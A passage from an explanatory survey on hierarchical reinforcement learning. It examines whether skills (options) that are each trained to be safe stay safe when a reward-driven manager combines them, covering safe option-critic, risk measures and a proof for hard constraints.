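# When a manager combines individually safe skills into an unsafe course of action

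## Managers, workers and what it means for a skill to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the program into two levels. An upper policy, the manager, chooses what to do over the next period, and a lower policy, the worker, picks the individual movements that carry it out. A skill is a stretch of behaviour, such as opening a door, that the manager can call up as a unit. Several methods train the skills to be safe and then train the manager on reward alone. This works only if safe skills stay safe when a manager combines them, and whether they do depends a good deal on what "skill" and "safe" mean.

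An imaginary warehouse robot illustrates the definitions. It carries bins from shelves to packing stations, along aisles it shares with people, and it has three skills. *Cruise* drives the robot along an aisle at up to 2 metres per second and ends at the next junction. *Turn* swings the robot into the crossing aisle. *Fetch* pulls up to a shelf, lifts a bin and ends once the bin is on board. The manager decides which skill to run and when.

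### States, actions and the temporal-difference error

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, start from the standard model of the field, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes a state (for the robot, its position, heading, speed and load) and takes a primitive action, such as a motor command. The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return.

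Many algorithms keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$. One step later a slightly better-informed estimate is available, and the gap between the two is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta = \underbrace{r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')}_{\text{new estimate}} - \underbrace{Q(s, a)}_{\text{old estimate}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Suppose the old estimate was 10, the step earned a reward of 1, the estimate for the new state is 8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $\delta = 1 + 7.2 - 10 = -1.8$. The step went worse than forecast, so the algorithm lowers its old estimate by a fraction of the gap. Once the estimates are right on average, the TD errors average zero, but they can still vary widely in states where outcomes are hard to predict. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) uses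 that variation as its measure of danger.

### Skills as options

A skill is technically called an option. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three things: a start set $I$ of states in which the manager may choose it, an internal policy $\pi$ that picks primitive actions while the option runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option ends when it reaches state $s$. One of their examples is a controller that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger. The controller can start only where the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step.

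The manager is then a policy over options. In state $s$ it picks an option whose start set contains $s$, the option controls the robot until its stopping rule ends it, and the manager picks again from wherever the robot now is. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, call this scheme call-and-return. The moment when one skill stops and the next begins is the hand-off. With options the TD error needs one change, because the next step may or may not bring a hand-off:

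$$\delta = r + \gamma\big[(1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')\big] - Q(s,o,a)$$

The bracket blends the value of carrying on with option $o$ and the value of the best fresh choice, each weighted by its probability.

Any policy over options determines a policy over primitive actions, which Sutton and colleagues call the flat policy. But the flat policy's choices usually depend on more than the current state. At the same position and speed, the robot accelerates if it is halfway through *cruise* and brakes if it is halfway through *fetch*. To predict the robot's next movement, an engineer has to know which skill is running as well as its position and speed.

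Start sets matter for safety because they limit when a manager can use an option. When Sutton and colleagues join two options in sequence, they leave out the second if the first ends outside the second's start set. If the start set for *turn* contains only speeds below half a metre per second, no manager can order a turn at full speed. Much of the later work drops this restriction. Bacon and colleagues assume that every option is available in every state, and remark that most algorithms for discovering options do the same. Jain and colleagues also make this assumption.

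### Managers that set subgoals

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents feudal reinforcement learning as the other main framework for hierarchies. In this framework, the manager gives the worker a goal instead of choosing from a set of skills, and the worker earns its reward by reaching that goal. Only the top level sees the reward from the environment, a principle called "reward hiding".

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a plain version of this. Every $k$ steps the manager emits a subgoal $g_t$, a desired change in the state, so that the worker's target is $s_t + g_t$. At each step the worker's reward is minus its distance from the target:

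$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

In between, a fixed formula adjusts $g$ so that the target does not move, and the manager receives the total environment reward over the $k$ steps. With this arrangement, a simulated four-legged robot learned to push blocks aside and to use one as a bridge. *S3* (2026), a method for choosing more stable subgoals, keeps the interval, the distance reward for the worker and the environment reward for the manager.

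The subgoal design is the harder of the two to make safe. The manager can set any target in a continuous space, so there is no finite list of skills to test. The worker's reward depends only on distance to the subgoal. If the subgoal is on the far side of a packing station, the reward favours a straight line through the people standing there, unless the designer adds a safety term or restricts the worker's actions. The hand-off also happens when the clock reaches $k$, whatever the robot is doing.

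### Why designers put safety in the skills

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, compares skills to subroutines in a computer program. A programmer can call a subroutine without knowing how it works, and can call the same one from many programs. This kind of reuse is attractive for safety. A team that has trained *cruise* to keep clear of people would like to use it for other tasks and in other warehouses without going through the near misses again.

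Skills also reduce the number of decisions a manager has to make. At ten motor commands a second, a ten-minute errand takes 6,000 primitive actions, but if skills last twenty seconds on average, the manager makes only thirty choices. Klissarov and colleagues note that planning in these longer steps gives errors in the agent's model of the world fewer chances to accumulate and makes it easier to trace which decision led to which outcome. However, a fixed set of skills may not include the best behaviour. If a door sticks, for example, the door-opening skill may lack the push and jiggle that would free it.

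The reason most relevant to safety comes from Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. Designers can easily reward a car for reaching its destination, but it is hard to write down everything that careful driving involves. Lin and Brown therefore learn skills from the preferences of many people who want different things but agree on what is dangerous. They then freeze the skills and train a new manager for each new task on the task reward alone, so the second stage needs no safety data. Freezing also keeps a skill's behaviour from changing while the manager learns. In the system of Nachum and colleagues, the worker keeps changing during that time, so the same subgoal may produce different behaviour later in training, and the researchers had to relabel old experience to compensate.

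Klissarov and colleagues use "modularity" to mean that someone can reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it works. Putting safety in the skills assumes that safety is modular too.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers who promise safe skills do not all promise the same thing.

Some have a hard constraint in mind, a list of state-action pairs that must never occur. Lin and Brown write the list as $X_{\text{unsafe}}$ and count a run as safe if it contains no pair on the list:

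$$(s_t, a_t) \notin X_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } t$$

For the warehouse robot, the list might include steering sharply above half a metre per second while carrying a bin, which could tip it over. A single occurrence makes the whole run unsafe.

A budget constraint is more forgiving. Every step has a cost $c(s,a)$, often zero, and the total must stay within a limit $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi$$

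The robot might incur one unit of cost for each second it spends within a metre of a person, with a limit of 60 units a shift. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations. One reason for its popularity is that costs add up just as rewards do, so algorithms can treat both alike. The formula limits the average total, so some shifts may exceed 60 units. A stricter version in the same survey requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1.

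Then there is low risk, where the concern is how widely outcomes vary or how bad the worst of them are. Three measures are common, for a return $G$ and a total cost $Z$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G] \le \xi, \qquad \Pr[\,s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\,] \le \xi, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \xi$$

Variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes the same as unexpectedly bad ones. The probability of harm ignores how severe the harm is. Wachi and colleagues explain that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so a budget constraint on expected visits also limits that probability. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, takes severity into account because it is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. The meaning of $\alpha$ in CVaR varies between papers. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained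 Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, treat it as a confidence level, so that 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses it for the worst fraction itself. In training, designers often replace the limit with a risk penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the score for variable or very bad outcomes. Jain and colleagues, for example, penalize the variance of the TD error.

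In the last, procedural meaning, a run is safe if every action in it passed a step rule, which is a permission check that covers one action at a time. Such rules are now common around AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and returns allow or deny. The check uses the caller's role, the tool, its arguments, the target and a few counters, which hold just enough history to enforce limits such as three calls a minute. A step rule with access to the complete state would be equivalent to a hard constraint, but in practice it has access to only a small part of the state.

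In reinforcement learning the corresponding technique is shielding, which blocks an action that would violate a formal specification. The main drawback, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Without a model of what comes next, the check considers only immediate danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but when the light turns red the car has too little room to stop.

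Their remedy is to rate a whole option by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps and averaging over the ways it might unfold:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A skill of fifty steps, each 99.9% safe, scores about 95%. The product includes only the steps up to $T$, when the option ends, so *cruise* gets a perfect score if it reaches the junction at full speed without incident, whatever the manager selects next.

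### The question in exact form

For a given one of the four criteria, a skill is safe alone if a single execution, from start to stop, meets that criterion from every state in the skill's start set. If every skill in a set is safe alone, does every run meet the criterion, whichever manager chooses the sequence?

The claim has to cover every manager because the design is meant for training new managers later, on rewards that nobody has written yet. Testing every sequence is impractical because three skills and thirty choices allow up to $3^{30}$ sequences, about 200 trillion, and training on reward steers a manager towards the ones with the highest reward. The reverse claim is trivial. If every sequence is safe and the manager may run any skill alone, then each skill is safe alone, because a single skill is a sequence of length one.

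To be safe alone, a skill must be safe from every state in its start set. Suppose engineers test *turn* from a standstill and find nothing wrong. If its start set contains only slow speeds, a manager whose robot arrives at the junction at 2 metres per second cannot choose *turn* and must first use another skill to slow down. If *turn* may start in any state, the tests covered only part of its start set, and *turn* was never safe alone under the definition. A manager can also exceed a budget even when every hand-off between skills is faultless. If each *fetch* uses 5 units against the limit of 60, one *fetch* is well within the limit, but thirteen in one shift use 65.

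## The view that each skill can look after its own safety

Some researchers answer that question with a yes. In the journal version of *Safe Option-Critic*, published in 2021, Jain and colleagues write that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, "the entire hierarchy would automatically be safe in behaviour". They give this as the motivation for their method, which they call a first step, and they do not prove it. (A proof that safe skills compose, published in 2026, covers only some kinds of constraint.)

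There are good reasons to make each skill responsible for its own safety. A manager never moves a motor itself; every movement of the warehouse robot comes from *cruise*, *turn* or *fetch*, so any collision has to happen while one of them is in control. The skills can also react sooner than the manager. If someone steps out from behind a shelf, *cruise* can brake at the next motor command, a tenth of a second later, whereas the manager may not choose a skill again for another twenty seconds.

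Safe option-critic turns this idea into a training method, and its equations show exactly where the manager drops out.

### How option-critic trains options

The method builds on option-critic, in which Bacon and colleagues train the options' internal policies, their stopping rules and the manager together, using the task reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. Previously, most researchers looked for useful subgoals first and then trained an option to reach each one, which in the worst case takes as much work as solving the whole task.

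As the name suggests, the system has an actor and a critic. The actor makes the choices, and the critic estimates how much return will follow from them. For an option $o$ that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the value is

$$Q(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s',o)$$

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for the action, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. $U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ still running. It has the same form as the bracketed term in the TD error for options, but uses $V(s')$, the average value of the manager's choices in $s'$, instead of the value of the best choice.

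The actor improves by gradient ascent. The algorithm works out how the expected return would change if it nudged each parameter, and then nudges them all in the direction that raises the return. Bacon and colleagues proved formulas for the parameters $\theta$ of the internal policies and the parameters $\nu$ of the stopping rules:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{return}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q(s,o,a)$$

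$$\frac{\partial\, \text{return}}{\partial \nu} = -\sum_{s',o} d'(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \nu}\, \big[Q(s',o) - V(s')\big]$$

The weights $d$ and $d'$ measure how often a run visits each state with each option active, with later visits counting for less. Under the policy formula, training makes an option favour actions that lead to a high return. The stopping formula compares the value of the running option with that of the manager's average choice. When *cruise* reaches a junction and the bin is around the corner, driving straight on is worth less than the average choice, so training makes *cruise* more likely to stop there. When Bacon and colleagues tried the method on a grid of four rooms, the options similarly tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as important.

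$Q(s,o,a)$ includes everything that happens after the action, including what later options do. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, where each option maximises its own reward regardless of the effect on the rest of the task. Option-critic therefore takes the whole hierarchy into account when it trains an option for reward. Safe option-critic keeps this global treatment of reward but adds a safety term that is local to one option.

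### From predictable states to safe options

The safety term comes from *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013). They argued that to stay safe, an agent should look for states where the effects of its actions are easy to predict, which they called controllable states. They measured controllability as the negative of the average absolute TD error. At every step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of $Q$ plus a multiple of controllability.

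Gehring and Precup tried this on a grid with slippery patches. An ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and a move out of a slippery cell gave a reward anywhere from −12 to 10, which also averages −1. The agent with the controllability term learned faster than one without it, and its returns varied less. In a helicopter simulator, a very heavy weight on controllability sped up early learning but made the agent too cautious to find the best way to fly.

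Jain and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the average size of the error with its variance, and they applied the term only to the state and option with which a run begins:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,o_0)}\big[\,Q(s_0,o_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,o_0)\,\big], \qquad C(s_0,o_0) = -\mathrm{Var}\big[\delta \mid s_0,o_0\big]$$

Controllability $C$ is at most zero and falls as outcomes become less predictable. The weight $\psi$ sets how much return the designer will give up for predictability. Setting $\psi$ to zero gives ordinary option-critic.

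To train on this objective, Jain and colleagues had to find out how the TD error changes when an option's policy changes. The journal version defines the error as

$$\delta(s,o,a) = R + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward the agent actually received. The policy parameters $\theta$ affect $U$. But $Q(s,o,a)$ contains the same sum over $U$, so any change in one cancels the change in the other, and the derivative of $\delta$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. The parameters can then affect controllability only by changing which action the option takes first. The full gradient is

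$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q(s,o,a) \;-\; \psi \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{o_0}(a \mid s_0)}{\partial \theta}\, \delta(s_0,o_0,a)^2$$

In the starting state, this amounts to scoring each action by $Q - \psi\delta^2$. Suppose a short cut over ice is worth 45 points and a detour 43, and the squared error averages 225 on the ice and zero on the detour. With $\psi = 0.1$, the short cut scores $45 - 22.5 = 22.5$ and the detour still scores 43, so training shifts the option towards the detour.

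The stopping rule's parameters $\nu$ also enter $\delta$ only through $U$, so they cancel, and they don't affect the first action. The penalty therefore adds nothing to their gradient, and an option learns when to stop from expected return alone, as in ordinary option-critic. The manager also learns from expected return alone.

Jain and colleagues interpret this as a division of responsibility. They assume that "each option takes care of its own safety" through its internal policy, and they add that the objective "implicitly does not bring changes at the policy over options level". When an option ends, the policy over options simply selects whichever option will bring the most return. They say in their 2018 preprint that options trained this way produce risk-averse behaviour overall.

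The penalty can still affect the manager indirectly. If *turn* becomes slow and careful at busy junctions, routes through those junctions earn less, and the manager will use them less. But if two options have the same expected return from a junction and one is far less predictable, nothing in the manager's training leads it to choose the more predictable one.

### What the penalty measures once the values are right

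Jain and colleagues use the cancellation only to simplify a gradient. The analysis in the rest of this subsection is an independent check on their equations, not one of their results.

If the critic's values are exact, the formula for $Q(s,o,a)$ can replace the last term in the definition of $\delta$:

$$\delta = R + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\,U - \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\,U\Big] = R - r(s,a)$$

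The TD error is just the reward minus its average. Its variance at the start of a run is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta \mid s_0,o_0] = \sum_a \pi_{o_0}(a \mid s_0)\,\mathrm{Var}[R \mid s_0,a]$$

so the penalty depends only on how noisy the reward is for the first movement. Suppose the warehouse robot starts every shift by rolling out of its charging dock, and the reward for that is always the same. Controllability is then a perfect zero for every option that starts this way, including one that goes on to race past the packing stations. The preprint's definition has even less to work with. It uses the average reward $r(s,a)$ in place of $R$, and with exact values that makes $\delta$ zero everywhere.

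In the four-room grid that Jain and colleagues used for their main test, the reward is 50 points for reaching the goal and zero for entering an ordinary cell. One hallway contains frozen cells, where the reward is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 15. A move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, which is sometimes the chosen one, so it goes the right way 85% of the time. For a step onto the ice from a cell with one frozen neighbour, the variance of the reward is $0.85 \times 15^2 \approx 191$. For the last step to the goal, it is $50^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 319$, so under the literal definition that step is riskier than the step onto the ice.

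The algorithm that Jain and colleagues give for the grid avoids this problem because it uses a sampled version of the error. It takes the value of the state the agent actually reached, where the definition takes an average over all the states it might have reached. With exact values, this gives

$$\hat\delta = \big[R - r(s,a)\big] + \gamma\Big[U(s',o) - \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)\,U(s'',o)\Big]$$

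The second bracket adds the randomness in where the step leads. An agent that slips on its way to the goal misses the 50 points for now, but it is still close to the goal, so the high value of its position makes up for nearly all of the missing reward. For a reasonably competent agent, the variance of the last step falls from 319 to less than 1, while that of the step onto the ice stays near 191.

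Even so, the sampled version looks only one step ahead. $U$ averages over everything that follows, so zero-mean noise cancels out. The exact value of a route that crosses the ice ten steps from now is therefore the same as that of an equally long route over ordinary floor.

Yet the agents in the experiments did learn to avoid ice that was many steps away, and two features of the set-up may explain why. First, each episode began in a random cell. An agent that starts next to the ice and steps onto it is penalised on its first move, and the option that was running learns not to step onto the ice from that cell. The option retains this learning when the agent arrives from the other side of the grid. Second, the algorithm strengthens the effect by applying the first move's penalty again at every step of the episode, although the gradient contains it only once.

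The other reason is that value estimates are not exact during training. Jain and colleagues point out that the estimates keep moving as new rewards come in, and they argue that the squared error therefore captures variation in the return from the first state onwards. Their critic had a step size of 0.5 on this grid, so it added half of each prediction error to its estimate. A reward of 15 on the ice moves an estimate by 7.5 points, and later updates pass part of that change on to the cells leading up to the ice. How long this lasts depends on the critic. Gehring and Precup noted that the part of their own measure that comes from poorly learned values shrinks as the estimates improve.

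Starting every episode from one fixed cell far from the ice would help separate these explanations. Jain and colleagues did not report such a test on the grid, although they list random restarts as one way to account for variability in the rest of the state space. The distinction matters for a robot that always starts at its dock, because it would not benefit from random starts.

### Tests on a frozen hallway and a puddle

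In the four-room test, Jain and colleagues trained four options for 500 episodes and repeated the training 50 times from scratch. An episode ended at the goal or after 500 steps. With $\psi = 0.1$, the return had a smaller standard deviation than with ordinary option-critic. The ordinary agents took the shortest route to the goal and used both hallways about equally. The agents with the penalty favoured the hallway without ice, and in the sample runs they went around the ice wherever they started.

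The two groups of agents also had different learning rates, because Jain and colleagues tuned each method separately. The critic's step size was 0.1 for the ordinary agents and 0.5 for the others, and the stopping rule's was 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the penalty. A second comparison isolated the penalty's effect by varying only $\psi$. A value of 0.1 also did best there, as it gave the highest average return and clearly reduced its spread. The preprint had reported a similar result over 200 trials with a smaller weight of 0.05 and milder ice, which gave rewards from −15 to 15 with equal probability.

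Jain and colleagues tested the same idea in puddle world, where the space is continuous. The agent moves around a 1-by-1 square in steps of 0.05, with some random drift, and gets 50 points when it comes close to one corner. A 0.4-by-0.4 puddle lies in the middle. Rewards in the puddle have mean 0 and standard deviation 8, and the rest of the floor gives no reward. The researchers trained two options in each of 50 trials. With $\psi = 0.015$, returns varied less from trial to trial and the agent visited the puddle less often.

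These are good results for such a simple penalty. The agents had no map of the hazards or list of forbidden cells, but they found the unreliable areas from the noise in their own rewards and learned to go around them. The penalty also adds little computation, since the algorithm has to calculate the TD error anyway.

### Three Atari games

Jain and colleagues also tried the method on three Atari games, with a neural network that learned from the screen. Ms. Pacman and the player in Amidar move around a maze while enemies chase them, and Q\*bert hops around a pyramid of cubes. The baseline was a version of option-critic that applies a small penalty for switching options. Each agent had four options and trained on 80 million frames. The table gives average scores over 100 test games in each of five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

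| Weight $\psi$ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

At the best weight for each game, the penalty raised the average score in all three. In Ms. Pacman the score rose by 19% and the standard deviation fell by 21%. In Q\*bert the score rose by only 5%, but the standard deviation fell by 45%. In Amidar the score rose by 22%, but the standard deviation also rose slightly, from 204 to 212. In Ms. Pacman and Amidar, the agent with the penalty also outscored four well-known methods that do not use options. In Q\*bert, the best of those methods scored 21,308, well ahead of any agent in the table.

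The best weight varies a lot between games, and no single weight beat the baseline in all three. A weight of 0.10 was best for Ms. Pacman and Amidar, but with it the Q\*bert agent scored 14% below its baseline. At 0.25, the Q\*bert agent's score fell to 298 points. Jain and colleagues attribute such failures to extreme risk aversion, which makes the agent explore too little to learn the game.

The collapse also shows a weakness in using spread to measure safety. The standard deviation of 134 is the smallest in the Q\*bert column because the agent does badly every time.

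Jain and colleagues went through some games frame by frame to see how the agents' play had changed. In a sample game of Ms. Pacman, the agent with the penalty went for the power pellets, which make the ghosts run away, and lost its first life later than the baseline agent did. In Amidar, it painted more rectangles, and surrounding a rectangle briefly makes the enemies harmless. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents understood where the variation in reward came from, which is reasonable but rests on a handful of games. During training, the penalty helped only slightly in Ms. Pacman and made no difference in Q\*bert, so most of the gain in those games appeared only in later tests.

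### Options that were safe in only part of the grid

In the four-room test, Jain and colleagues mapped the action each of the four trained options would take in every cell. These maps are the most revealing result for the claim about safe parts. Most of the options trained with the penalty tended to avoid the frozen hallway. But each option learned to act safely in only part of the grid, and the combined policy was more reasonable than any single option. The manager switched between options in much the same pattern as in the baseline.

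The claim was that safe parts make a safe whole. The experiment did not test this, because the premise that each part is safe did not hold. Every option in this system may start in any cell, so an option that behaves well in only half the grid is not safe alone. The system as a whole was safer than its individual options.

This is probably because the manager and the options learned together. An option gets most of its practice in the cells where the manager uses it, so it becomes competent there and stays poorly trained elsewhere. The manager then keeps using it where it gets the most reward. The hierarchy's safety therefore depends partly on a match between options and places that only this manager has learned. If the warehouse team's first manager used *cruise* only in wide aisles, *cruise* may never have learned to slow down in narrow ones. A new manager with a reason to use it in narrow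 aisles could then send it through them too fast.

### Conditions the tests did not cover

Jain and colleagues evaluated only agents whose options and manager had trained together on the same task, so they never tested the options with a new manager. Testing reuse would require freezing the options, training a new manager on a new reward and counting how often the agent enters the hazard. In a related experiment with ordinary options, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal to another room after 1,000 episodes and found that their agent recovered faster than agents without options. But they measured how many steps it took to reach the goal, and their grid contained no hazards.

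The hazards in the grid and the puddle also offered no extra reward. Frozen cells gave the same average reward as ordinary ones, so the only reason to cross them was to save time. That incentive is weak, since at a discount factor of 0.99 a ten-step detour lowers the value of the 50-point goal by about 5 points. Real hazards often do bring extra reward. For example, a robot that drives fast past people delivers more bins an hour. A manager that learns from return alone then has an incentive to choose whichever option takes the most risk, and the penalty on the first move alone would have to outweigh it. The Atari games do mix danger with reward, but Jain and colleagues judged the agents by their scores and did not count harmful events separately.

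Measuring danger by noise in the reward also misses predictable harm. If a robot damages its load in the same way on every trip, the critic learns to predict the loss and the TD error disappears. The lower average return may still discourage the behaviour, but only if the reward penalises the damage.

### What Jain and colleagues proposed next

Several of the extensions that Jain and colleagues suggest would relax the assumptions behind these results. One is to apply the penalty to every pair of state and option along a run, whereas the current objective covers only the first pair. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018), which they cite in support of squared TD errors, gives a recursive equation for the variance of the return, in which each state's variance depends on that of the states after it. In *Learning Options using Constrained Return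 Variance*, Jain and Precup later penalised the variance of the whole return, which changed the gradients for the stopping rule and the manager as well.

They also suggest limiting the states in which each option may start. In the four-room grid, that could keep each option to the area where it learned to avoid the ice. Another idea is to begin training with a small $\psi$, so that the agent explores freely, and raise it later.

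The last proposal extends the penalty up the hierarchy, using a mixture of options that differ in how cautious they are. In the preprint, Jain and colleagues describe a manager that selects an option according to how much controllability is desirable in that part of the environment, while the options keep training as before. This manager would take risk into account when choosing, whereas in the original method only the options do so.

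## A proof that safe skills compose, and the constraints it covers

Jain and colleagues assumed that safe options make a safe hierarchy. Lin and Brown prove this for one of the four meanings of safety, the hard constraint. If no skill ever produces a forbidden state-action pair, a manager that knows only the task reward can switch between skills freely, and the whole run will contain no forbidden pair. In their conference slides, Lin and Brown write that the manager solves the task and "the low-level skills provide safety".

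The proof takes a few lines, but getting skills that satisfy its premise is harder. The argument fails for budget constraints, as Lin and Brown show with a counterexample.

### Learning skills from people who want different things

The training data consist of comparisons. A user looks at two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. In one test environment, each user wants a ball to roll to a different corner of a square map, but all of them want it to stay out of certain zones. Lin and Brown split each user's reward accordingly:

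$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

Here $z$ is the user's goal, which the algorithm never observes. The shared part is $-K$ for a forbidden pair and zero for any other pair.

The penalty has to be large enough that no goal is worth a violation. For recordings of $L$ steps, the condition is

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

The right-hand side is the largest possible difference in user reward between two recordings. If user rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a recording lasts 50 steps, $K$ must exceed 100. With $K$ that large, every user ranks every safe recording above every unsafe one, even if their other preferences differ.

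The designer could fit one reward model to everybody's choices and add it to the reward for the new task. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, such a model ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But it also rewards the goals of the majority. If most users like the left-hand corner, the combined reward favours moving the ball left even when the new target is on the right. The designer also has to choose a weight for the learned reward, and the agent is unsafe if the weight is too small and neglects its task if it is too large.

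Lin and Brown therefore learn skills from the comparisons. A neural network, the encoder, compresses 16 comparisons from one user into four numbers, the latent variable $z'$, that estimate what that user wants. A reward model uses the state, the action and $z'$ to predict the user's choices. Training improves the predictions while keeping the values of $z'$ close to a simple probability distribution, the prior.

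The worker is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z')$, and each fixed value of $z'$ gives one skill. The worker learns by maximising the learned reward on a fixed dataset in Safe-VPL, and directly from the comparisons in Safe-CPL. Lin and Brown then freeze the worker and train a manager that outputs $z'$ and may change it at every time step.

Safety got worse when Lin and Brown used fewer comparisons per user but kept the total number the same. They explain that a user who sees two unsafe recordings still has to pick one. With few other comparisons from that user, the model can mistake the less dangerous recording for one the user likes.

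### Joining safe segments

Under the condition on $K$, and with unlimited data, the learned reward for every $z'$ ranks safe runs above unsafe ones. Lin and Brown conclude that a worker that is optimal for this reward produces only safe runs, "if safe trajectories are feasible". A run under the manager is a chain of segments, each of which comes from one skill:

$$\tau = \tau^{(1)} \circ \tau^{(2)} \circ \cdots \circ \tau^{(m)}$$

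Every state-action pair in $\tau$ belongs to one of the segments, so if no segment contains a forbidden pair, neither does $\tau$. This holds regardless of the order of the skills or why the manager chose them.

This last step doesn't depend on crowds or preferences. If each skill never breaks a hard constraint when started from any state in its start set, no sequence of those skills will break it, provided that the manager starts each skill only from a state in its start set. For example, the warehouse robot must not steer sharply while moving fast with a bin on board. If *cruise*, *turn* and *fetch* each meet that constraint from their start sets, any sequence of the three will meet it under the same condition.

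The harder step is getting from preferences to skills that are safe alone. A worker can avoid forbidden pairs only if a safe continuation exists. Lin and Brown need one for every segment, so one must exist in every state where the manager might start a skill. A robot moving too fast to stop before a shelf has no safe continuation, even if nothing it has done so far is forbidden. The strict definition of "safe alone" excludes such states from the start set. A worker that is only the best available policy may still start in one, because here any skill can start in any state.

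Randomness causes another problem, which Lin and Brown do not discuss. Suppose the penalty $K$ is 100, and a shortcut gains 2 points of reward but ends in a forbidden zone once in a hundred runs. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the optimal worker takes the shortcut, even though every user prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. Ranking finished runs correctly is therefore not enough to keep the worker out of forbidden zones when actions have uncertain results. An infinite penalty, which Lin and Brown call the ideal, would remove the problem, and so would an environment without randomness.

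### A bound for imperfect skills

Real skills are never quite optimal. Lin and Brown write $\delta$ for the amount by which a skill's expected utility, its total reward with penalties included, falls short of the best possible. In a run of $m$ segments, let $\delta_i$ be the shortfall of the skill in segment $i$, and let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest shortfall of any skill. Their bound on the expected number of violations is then

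$$N \le \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_m}{K} \le \frac{m\,\delta_{\max}}{K}$$

With 20 segments, a largest shortfall of 0.5 and a penalty of 100, the bound is $20 \times 0.5 / 100 = 0.1$, or one violation in ten runs on average.

The bound grows with the number of segments. If a manager changes skill at every step of a 500-step run, then $m = 500$ and the same skills give a bound of 2.5. This bound is pessimistic because it counts a whole run's shortfall for each one-step segment.

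In another respect, the bound is too optimistic. Lin and Brown reason that a skill's penalties can at most equal its shortfall in score from the best safe skill. But breaking a rule can also earn extra reward, which offsets part of the penalty. Suppose a forbidden shortcut gains 60 points and incurs a 100-point penalty. A skill that takes it once per run falls 40 points short of the best safe skill. The formula gives a bound of $40/100 = 0.4$ violations per run, but the skill commits one.

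A simple correction is to add the largest gain in user reward, $B$, that a skill can make over the best safe skill in a segment:

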